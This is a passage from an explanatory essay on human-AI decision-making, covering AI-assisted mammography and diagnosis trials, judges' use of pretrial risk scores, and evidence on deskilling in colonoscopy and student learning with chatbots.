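| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening caught 338 of the 420 cancers in the AI group, a sensitivity of about 80%. Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers than those without it, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. They found one cancer for every 181 readings, compared with one for every 419 in the group without AI. Few AI decision-support tools have passed such a large randomised test.

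The result for interval cancers is less certain. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports a 12% reduction, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The study was designed to show only that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the upper end of the range falls just within that limit.

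The counts also don't show how much the extra detections helped. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up over the next two years. If the two groups started out with equal numbers of cancers, most of the extra ones would not have surfaced in that time. Some would have surfaced later, and finding those early may have helped a great deal. Others might never have caused harm and so would be overdiagnosed. Hernström and colleagues report, somewhat reassuringly, that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the AI group had no more of the low-grade, non-invasive growths that cause most concern about overdiagnosis. But as Sánchez points out, none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

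The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, its radiologists were mostly experienced, and it did not record race or ethnicity. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* reports that the researchers have not yet evaluated whether the AI is worth its cost.

MASAI also had no group in which the AI read the scans alone, so the trial shows that one radiologist with AI can do better than two without, but it can't show synergy. Other studies suggest that the AI alone would have done well. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The AI caught 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader 43.7%, though the AI also flagged 5.7% of healthy women, compared with the reader's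 4.8%. These sensitivities are lower than MASAI's partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, which gave more cancers time to appear. When the researchers later ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the scans differed so much from the earlier ones that they had to reset its threshold. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, describes a Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues in which AI alone performed about as well as two radiologists.

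Still, the radiologists in MASAI used their own judgment. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in the software's highest-risk group, despite the instruction to recall them unless the alarm was obviously false. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have raised the recall rate in the AI group from 2.1% to 7.2%.

A low score did not rule out cancer either. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that an older version of a mammography model gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have checked the mammograms for about one in eight of those cancers with the older version, and about one in fifteen with the newer.

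### Open-ended diagnosis

AI has helped doctors more with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to call a woman back after a mammogram, than with choosing among many possibilities, such as the dozens of diseases that could explain a fever, a rash and painful joints.

Sánchez's review includes only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, doctors who could use GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023, scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

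The scores measured diagnostic reasoning and allowed partial credit. Doctors with access to the model scored 16 points lower than the model alone, net of any points they gained over it. They may have lost points without ever seeing a correct answer to reject, because a chatbot's reply depends on the question. A doctor who asks about one symptom may never see the diagnosis the model would have given for the whole case.

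This was one trial with an old model. Newer systems do much better alone, so it matters more how doctors would use them. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and physicians 47%.

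The doctors in the hard cases were at a disadvantage. Dmytro Syzov (2026) notes in *Microsoft says its AI outperforms doctors' diagnoses in complex cases* that they worked individually, whereas a hospital would normally give such cases to specialists or a team, neither of which the study tested. Syzov adds that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models rather than the panel Microsoft built around them. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that a simulation cannot show whether real patients would do better.

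The headline comparison is between the AI alone and doctors working without it. A doctor who consulted MAI-DxO might score well above 36%, but the GPT-4 trial suggests we shouldn't assume she would reach 83%. If, like the person in the table, she corrected half of the system's mistakes and changed a tenth of its right answers to wrong ones, she would be about as accurate as the system alone.

Sánchez concludes that AI has helped clinicians with bounded detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis. The evidence for detection is much stronger. Besides MASAI, it includes a trial of software that highlights growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Among the trial's 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of those examined with the software and 40.4% of those examined without it. The trial did not measure cancer or deaths. The evidence on open-ended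 diagnosis is thin enough that a good trial of current models could change the conclusion.

### What makes a combination work

People did badly at spotting fake reviews, where there were only two possible answers, so the number of possible diagnoses can't be the whole explanation. Whether people or the AI are better at the task explains more. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that when people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, with an effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with an effect size of -0.54. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems analyzed.

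In the 2026 analysis, AI also tended to improve people's performance much more when it was better at the task than they were. So the tasks with the most augmentation can also have the least synergy, as with the fake reviews. If AI keeps improving and people's skills don't, more decisions will fit this pattern.

An organisation can avoid some of this by dividing the work. In most of the decision experiments from 2024, the AI and the person each produced a complete answer, and the person then chose between them. Only three experiments fixed in advance which parts of the task each would do. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but with so few experiments it could be due to chance. The 2026 analysis, which had more data, found more augmentation and more synergy where people and AI divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as something to test in future experiments, because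 they tested many features without adjusting for the number of tests, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

Writing and design tasks may be easier to divide between a person and an AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that when people chose from a fixed set of options, human-AI combinations scored 0.27 below the better of the person or the AI working alone. When people created something, the combinations scored 0.19 above it, though that gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person can supply the idea for a picture or a report while the AI fills in the routine detail. With the work split this way, neither has to judge the other's whole answer.

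The MASAI trial also divided the work between software and radiologists. The software selected which scans a second radiologist would read, a choice nobody made under double reading because two radiologists read every scan. The radiologists still decided whom to recall. They looked at each scan before seeing the software's marks, so they could compare the marks with their own view.

Accuracy also depends on how people's answers are combined with the AI's. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, published by the Max Planck Society, describes a study that used more than 2,100 written cases and over 40,000 diagnoses by medical professionals and five language models. The researchers simulated groups and pooled their members' diagnoses. Groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the individual professionals on average. But mixed groups of people and models did best, and adding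 just one model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, improved accuracy.

Pooling judgments works when the members of a group make different mistakes. Suppose three diagnosticians each get 70% of yes-or-no cases right and decide by majority vote. The majority is right 78% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 70% if they all miss the same cases. In the study, people and language models tended to miss different cases, and when the models failed, a person often knew the answer. The advantage of combining them was larger for open-ended questions. That makes sense, because two diagnosticians who are both wrong will seldom name the same wrong disease, so a diagnosis that several of them reach separately is probably right.

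A doctor who sees the AI's suggestion first may lose this advantage. If she adopts its mistakes, as happens in experiments with deliberately wrong advice, combining her answer with the AI's adds little. That may be why pooling helped with open-ended diagnosis while access to GPT-4 did not, though the two studies used different cases and scoring, which makes a direct comparison risky. The Max Planck study also used written descriptions rather than patients, and covered diagnosis but not treatment. A hospital that copied the study's best groups would need several doctors for each case, and many hospitals can't spare them.

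### Better answers and the power to decide

When AI helps people make better decisions, it can give them more power over what happens to them and others, which supports the extension view. Radiologists in the MASAI trial found more of the cancers they were looking for when they used the software, and the health service could screen the same number of women with far fewer hours of reading. If doctors find a woman's tumour while it is small, she may have treatment options that she would not have had a year later.

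Accuracy figures don't show who made the decision. Imagine two doctors who each work with an AI that is right in 83 cases out of 100. One accepts everything it proposes and scores 83. The other reads every file, corrects eight of the AI's mistakes, changes eight of its right answers to wrong ones, and also scores 83. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, both have formal authority, but only the second has much real authority. A hospital that records only the final diagnoses can't tell the two doctors apart. To do that, it would have to record each doctor's own diagnosis before she saw the AI's, and how often she then changed it.

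Sometimes people could get better results by giving up the choice. The participants who judged hotel reviews would have scored 73% instead of 69% if they had followed the AI every time. Pooling also takes the final decision away from each doctor, because a rule combines the answers. Whoever decides how much each vote counts gains the kind of power a bank's risk department has when it sets a cut-off for loans. A doctor who used to decide alone loses real power, but her patient may not mind if the diagnosis is more often right and somebody will still listen when he thinks it is wrong.

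Most of these experiments also measure people while the AI is available. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates don't establish how skills change over time. We therefore can't use these estimates to test the erosion view's prediction that people lose the knowledge they need to overrule a system.

In MASAI, decision power shifted in several ways. Radiologists still decided whom to recall, and often went against the software. But on more than nine in ten scans, a second radiologist no longer had a say. The trial's designers chose the score that triggered a second reading, and so decided which women got one. Women could decline to take part, and 172 did. Those who stayed had no say in the cut-off, although under double reading they had no say in how many radiologists read their scans either.

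## When judges see a risk score, who decides?

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides, often in minutes, whether the person can go home before trial. A person released on a *signature bond*, or on their own recognizance, pays nothing and promises to return to court. With cash bail, the person must first deposit a set sum, and people who can't raise it stay in jail. The judge has to weigh the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime against the harm of jailing someone who hasn't been convicted. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites an estimate that people awaiting trial make up two thirds of American jail inmates.

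Many judges now see a risk score before they decide. Researchers can compare the recommendation with the judge's decision in each case, count how often the two differ, and sometimes find out what happened next. They can therefore see who actually decides more clearly than they could from a hospital file that contains only the final diagnosis.

### From nine facts to a recommendation

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which researchers built with money from a foundation, Arnold Ventures. It uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. It does not use race or gender. The PSA adds up points for these facts to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime.

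The PSA's designers got its weights from about 750,000 past cases and, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, apparently rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easy. The PSA is closer to the points formula that Burgess devised for Illinois prisoners in the 1920s than to modern machine learning. Pretrial tools like it have AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73, so they rank defendants better than chance but make many mistakes.

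A risk score alone does not settle what the judge should do. Each jurisdiction has its own table, called the Decision Making Framework, which turns the scores into a recommendation and reflects local resources and how much risk people there will tolerate. For example, a 22-year-old arrested for shoplifting who has a charge pending and missed a court date last year might score 4 out of 6 for the risk of missing court. For the same score, the recommendation might be a signature bond in one county and cash bail in the next.

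### A simulated court without judges

It is hard to test whether software would do better than judges because no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, a difficulty known as the selective labels problem. Researchers can't simply assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record, because the judge may have jailed them for something she noticed in court.

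Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, got round part of the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Courts assigned cases more or less at random, so both kinds of judge saw similar defendants. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of those released miss court or commit a crime. A strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 14 do. By jailing ten more people, the strict judge prevents four of these failures.

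Of the 90 defendants the lenient judge released, the software then picks the ten with the highest risk scores to jail. Because all 90 were in fact released, the researchers know how each of them behaved and don't have to guess what a jailed person would have done. If six of those ten were among the 18 failures, 12 failures remain among the other 80 defendants, two fewer than under the strict judge at the same release rate.

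This method cannot show what would happen if software released people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. For those defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues had to test a range of assumptions. Judges might also care about something other than the outcome the software predicts. That is less likely in this setting, because by law bail judges are supposed to consider only flight and rearrest. The gains also remained when the researchers checked whether judges were taking defendants' jobs and marriages into account.

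In simulations, the software cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failure to appear in court, though violent crime fell as well. The software could achieve these gains and also reduce racial disparities.

The gains were large because the judges ranked defendants poorly. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they released people with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as people with a 48% risk. They were too lenient with high-risk people facing a minor charge and too harsh with low-risk people facing a serious one. Strict judges jailed extra people from across the risk range instead of starting with the riskiest.

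Rambachan later reanalysed the data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions only where they made such mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to them. Whether replacing all their decisions would be better depended on how one weighs crime against jail.

All these gains come from simulations in which the software decides instead of the judge. No court in the study worked that way. To find out how seeing the score affects judges who still make the decision, researchers had to show it to them in some cases and not in others.

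### Two trials with the judge in charge

The first randomised field trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. It ran for 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). Court staff numbered cases as they came in, and the judge got a printout of the PSA scores and recommendation only for even-numbered cases, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

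In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they had seen it and in 69.9% when they had not. On balance, seeing the recommendation changed about one decision in eighteen to match it, and the other agreements would have happened anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, that judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, makes its influence sound much larger.

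Did it reduce mistakes? A judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or offends, or by demanding cash from someone who would have behaved without it. Nobody can observe mistakes of the second type directly, but the trial can still measure whether the total changed. Let *m* be the share of all cases in which the judge gave a signature bond and the person misbehaved, *c* the share with cash bail, and *q* the unknown share who would misbehave on a signature bond. Cash bail then went to *q* − *m* people who would have misbehaved and to *c* − (*q* − *m*) who wouldn't. Adding the two types of mistake gives

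total mistakes = *m* + *c* − (*q* − *m*) = *c* + 2*m* − *q*

Staff in effect split the cases at random, so *q* should be the same with and without the printout. It therefore cancels out when we subtract one total from the other. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either type of mistake for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

The researchers also asked what would have happened if the tool's recommendations had taken effect automatically. The trial did not test this, so they could only calculate a range of possible results. Following the tool alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' decisions did, especially for non-white defendants. They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model, and its decisions were harsher than the judges' too.

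*Triage Score* (2026), by Imai, Shin and colleagues, reports a newer and larger trial with a different result. It covers 9,855 cases from four counties in Utah, where a judge makes the first decision alone from a computer file, with no hearing. The file contains the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and, for a random selection of defendants, the PSA. Judges released 23.6% of people without cash bail when they saw the PSA, compared with 18.3% when they didn't. With nearly 5,000 cases in each group, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

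The table below compares the trials, using percentages calculated from the published case counts and shares. "Release" means a decision not to demand cash bail. A few people counted as released stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release | 64% | 65% |
| Judges released, without the tool | 75% | 18% |
| Judges released, with the tool | 74% | 24% |
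| Judges agreed with the tool, without seeing it | 70% | 42% |
| Judges agreed with the tool after seeing it | 76% | 48% |

The tool recommended release about equally often in Wisconsin and Utah. It was harsher than Wisconsin's judges and much more lenient than Utah's, mainly because the two groups of judges were so different. Judges' agreement with the tool rose by about six points in both trials, although it started far lower in Utah.

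In Dane County, judges who saw the printout were more likely to follow its recommendation, whether it was for cash bail or a signature bond. They rejected 48% of cash bail recommendations when they saw them, compared with 57% when they didn't. For signature bonds, the rate was 11% when they saw the recommendation and 15% when they didn't. These changes cancelled out, so the overall release rate stayed almost the same. In Utah, nearly all the change was towards leniency. When the tool recommended release, judges released about 20% of people without seeing the recommendation and 28% after seeing it. When the tool recommended against release, seeing the recommendation made hardly any difference.

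The Utah judges decided more leniently, but it is harder to tell whether they decided better. A risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released, but a judge also needs to know how cash bail would change that risk. Suppose a man and a woman each have a 30% risk of rearrest if released. Cash bail would cut his risk to 10% but leave hers at 30%, perhaps because she would lose her job while in jail. They have the same score and will usually get the same recommendation, even though cash bail would protect the public only in his case.

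Imai and colleagues compared the judges' decisions under many different assumptions about how much harm bail, crime and needless detention do. The more harm they attributed to cash bail itself, the more often decisions made with the PSA came out better. A county can therefore learn from the trial that showing judges the PSA will probably make strict ones more lenient, but it still has to decide how bad it is to jail someone who would have come back to court anyway.

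### How judges use the right to override

In both trials, judges kept a great deal of discretion. Virginia introduced a risk score for felony sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones. But over time, judges appeared to use the scores less and their own discretion more. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

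Part of the reason was that judges went easy on young defendants, who had high scores because young people reoffend more. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. These judges overrode the score badly if the only aim is to prevent crime, but if a 19-year-old also deserves less blame than a 40-year-old, they were applying a value that the score leaves out. Their other departures from the advice are harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges gave Black defendants longer sentences relative to the advice.

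Bail is a cleaner test because the law gives judges fewer aims to pursue. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt a pretrial risk score. These judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

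A judge might override the algorithm because she disagrees about how much risk is acceptable, or because she thinks it has misjudged this defendant. Only the second reason tests her skill at prediction. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. Because the release rates matched, a judge wasn't penalized for leniency, and she did worse than the algorithm only if the defendants she chose to release committed more misconduct than the ones it would have chosen.

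Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen at random whom to override. The 10% who did better than the algorithm met a requirement for synergy.

The better judges were no more experienced than the others and had similar politics, but far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have done better because of how they used facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they said they paid attention to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. They were also more likely to order treatment or counselling instead of demanding money. The weaker judges gave more importance to demographic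 factors, including race.

To check this, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group of judges using only the recorded facts. The better judges outperformed the model of them, so whatever they added from outside the records was useful, but the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so what they added was mostly noise. For example, the weaker judges put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, which predict little. After hearing a case in which somebody on pretrial release had been charged with a serious violent crime, they also released fewer of the low-risk defendants who came next. Their release rate dropped by up to about 12 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

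These results rest on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which the researchers extrapolated from judges with different release rates. They got similar results with several methods and definitions of misconduct. But the sample includes only 62 judges, so the top 10% is about six people, and the account of what they did differently is only suggestive.

The two studies compared different things, which helps explain why these results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the judges did better than the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations, which depended on the county's choice of cutoff, and most of the tool's extra mistakes came from recommending cash bail too often. Angelova and colleagues removed the cutoff from the comparison and tested only whether the judges or the tool ranked defendants better. A tool can rank people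 well and still give bad advice if the table that converts its scores into recommendations is too strict. The tools and courts also differed, so the cutoff may not explain the whole gap.

### Recommendations as defaults

Albright's study of Kentucky suggests that how much power the advice has over judges depends on how a court presents it. Kentucky's judges already had a risk level of low, moderate or high for each defendant. In June 2011, a new state policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The method for calculating risk stayed the same, so the recommendation gave judges no new prediction.

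Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, which had no new recommendation. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% in the low- and moderate-risk cases. Some of that increase may have come from the risk levels rather than the recommendation, because the policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, and not all of them had done so before. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright found that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases just below the line between moderate and high risk.

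Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with no risk factors who faced minor charges. The judges must have already known that these defendants were low-risk, so they could not have learned anything from the software.

Albright argues that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to the judge. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can share the blame with whoever designed the recommendation. The data fit this explanation but don't measure blame directly. Some judges may instead have taken the policy as a statement of what the state wanted.

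McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, worked out how such a cost changes decisions. A judge who cares only about the outcome should release a defendant when the risk of misconduct is no higher than

*a*/(*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the harm of jailing someone who would have behaved and *b* is the harm of releasing someone who doesn't. This is the bank's formula for its cut-off with different letters. If *b* is four times *a*, the judge should release anyone with a risk up to 20%.

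Now suppose the software recommends jail, and the judge expects personal trouble worth another 3*a* if she releases the defendant and it goes wrong. Her cut-off falls to 1/(1 + 4 + 3), or 12.5%. She will jail a man whose risk she puts at 15%, even though she thinks it would be better to release him. A recommendation to release can have the opposite effect. If it makes a failed release half as bad for her, 2*a* instead of 4*a*, her cut-off rises to 33%. Neither recommendation changes her view of the defendant or of how bad crime and jail are.

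The recommendation has become a default that the judge needs a reason to depart from. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, and they take the scores' fading influence in Virginia as reassurance about automation bias. But in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a judge can give up some of her real authority without trusting the software at all, if she fears being criticized for ignoring it and turning out to be wrong.

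McLaughlin and Spiess suggest giving recommendations less often when judges find them hard to reject, and giving none when the software's prediction is uncertain. Withholding a recommendation in borderline cases loses some information, but it leaves the judge free to act on what she has seen. Their argument is theoretical, and neither the Dane County nor the Utah trial tested it.

Utah's results fit the idea that judges use advice as cover. The judges there were strict, and only recommendations for leniency changed their decisions. They also decided without a hearing, so they had less evidence of their own to weigh against the printout. Either could explain why the PSA changed the release rate in Utah but not in Dane County.

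### Who gained power over bail?

Judges in these courts kept all their formal authority but lost some real authority. The loss was small in the two trials, where the tool changed the balance of agreement in about six cases out of 100. It was larger for marginal cases in Kentucky and seems to have shrunk over time in Virginia.

The people who gained the most power were those who decide what the scores should lead to. This is clearest in Kentucky, because the predictions stayed the same and only the recommendation changed. Whoever chose to attach a lenient recommendation to "moderate" scores affected bail decisions across the state. With the PSA, the foundation's researchers chose the nine facts and their weights for every jurisdiction, and each jurisdiction's table determines what a score of 4 leads to.

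Even with better statistics, people would still have to choose how to weigh the harm of a night in jail against the harm of a missed court date. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the Dane County trial to look for scoring and recommendation rules that would do more good than the existing ones. A computer can search for the best rule only after somebody has put a number on each harm. Judges used to make that trade-off case by case and rarely had to state it.

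Most judges used the discretion they kept badly when predicting risk. By following the scores, they would have released safer people at the same overall rate. There is also evidence of racial bias in overrides outside Virginia. Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention* reports a study by the Data Collaborative for Justice, which found that New York judges were more likely to ignore recommendations to release Black defendants. But the Dane County judges also spared many people cash bail that the county's own table would have imposed unnecessarily, and Virginia's judges continued to treat youth as a reason for mercy. In those cases, they were mostly correcting the system's strictness or aims rather than its ranking of defendants.

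A court could try to keep the good overrides and prevent the bad ones. Angelova and colleagues suggest learning from the most skilled judges and constraining the least skilled. Banning all overrides would lose what the best judges know about addiction, illness and poverty. The court could instead let only those judges override the score, but it would first have to identify them, and judges' experience and politics would not help it do so. Angelova and colleagues needed nearly three and a half years of cases to identify about six.

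## Do people who rely on AI lose the ability to decide without it?

A judge who has the right to override a risk score can use that right well only if she can still assess a defendant without the score. The erosion view predicts that people who rely on software will gradually lose this kind of ability, a process researchers call deskilling.

A loan officer who has worked with an AI risk score for five years may have lost the skill of estimating a borrower's risk from the accounts. Or she may still have the skill but have lost the habit of using it before she looks at the screen. The courier applying for the loan could lose confidence in her own values. If she asks a chatbot whether being her own boss is worth the debt, and then asks it about every choice of that kind, she may come to doubt that she knows what she wants.

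To show that people have lost a skill by relying on AI, researchers have to test them without it before and after a period of use. They also need a comparison group that never used it, because ability also changes with practice, age and workload. Researchers have to make sure that the people they test are trying, because someone who returns to their earlier performance when offered a bonus for accuracy still had the skill.

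To show that people have lost the habit of forming their own view, researchers would have to find that they do it less often after months of having AI answers available. Confidence in one's values is the hardest to measure, because nobody can mark the answers right or wrong. Possible signs that a person has lost it include regret and asking permission for choices they used to make alone.

### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

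The best evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for precancerous growths called adenomas. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they search. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The centres introduced the AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

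In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without the software, or 22.4%. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those patients. Detection fell at all four centres. A drop this large would rarely occur by chance, though the data are compatible with a true fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

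When the software was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was no better than before it arrived. In a trial that compared only the AI days with the other days, the software would have appeared to raise detection by three percentage points, although both rates were below the old one. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have overstated the benefits of such software in this way. Among the most worrying growths, doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and eight cancers compared with six, but these numbers are too small to rule out a change.

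Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't depend on laboratory results.

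| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, but almost none of that gain remained afterwards once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups of patients. Without the adjustment, the doctors seemed to have kept some of the gain, but their last group of patients was older and included fewer people with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors found fewer polyps. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed. Of the 13 doctors, six found polyps less often at the end than at the start, five more often and two about as often.

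### Why the two studies may differ

The Polish doctors worked without the software on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. An earlier eye-tracking experiment, which both studies cite, found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when software was marking polyps. If doctors get used to waiting for a marker instead of searching the whole picture, they will miss more polyps on days without the software, but may recover once they stop using it for good. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary.

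That would make it a lost habit more than a lost skill. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raised the same possibility in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, asking whether someone with 27 years of experience could really lose a skill in three months.

Osmani also pointed to workload. The Polish study counted 1,382 colonoscopies in the three months after the software arrived, compared with 795 before. Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free slots for people on their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come.

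The two studies also counted different things. Critics of the software say the extra polyps it finds are mostly very small. If the Polish doctors mostly missed very small adenomas, a count of polyps of 5 mm or more would hardly show it. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the software, which would give them little reason to get worse without it. The software did not improve their detection rate, and some doctors in the study found its sound signal disturbing.

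The two studies' results may differ less than they appear to. The data for the experienced Norwegian doctors are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of nearly three. A true loss of three or four points would fit both studies.

Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without ever using the software. In Norway this matters most for the inexperienced doctors, who did their final examinations nearly two years into the study on average. They should have improved with practice over that time, so a flat result could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which periods with and without AI would come in random order. Until such a trial is done, the Polish result is a warning that needs testing.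 Sánchez treats it the same way and cites no other direct evidence that AI has deskilled doctors.

Both studies also tested doctors who had learned to find polyps before they used the software. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees taught with such software went on to do better colonoscopies, but their retrospective study covered only six doctors.

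### Students who practised with a chatbot

People who are still learning may never learn a skill if a tool does the work for them. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. Others used a version that gave hints instead of answers and drew on solutions and common mistakes that teachers had supplied. A third group had only their books and notes. All the students then took an exam without AI.

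During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the safeguarded version scored 127% higher. In the exam, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the safeguarded version did about as well as those without AI.

The safeguards therefore removed most of the harm, but even a huge improvement in practice scores led to no clear gain in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have misjudged who was learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Students with generative AI spent less time on maths problems and retained less of what the problems were meant to teach, and the effect varied with age and supervision.

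### Adopting an answer without checking it

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over a defined task, such as a long multiplication, but stays in charge of the reasoning.

In three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one, with a confident explanation, to others.

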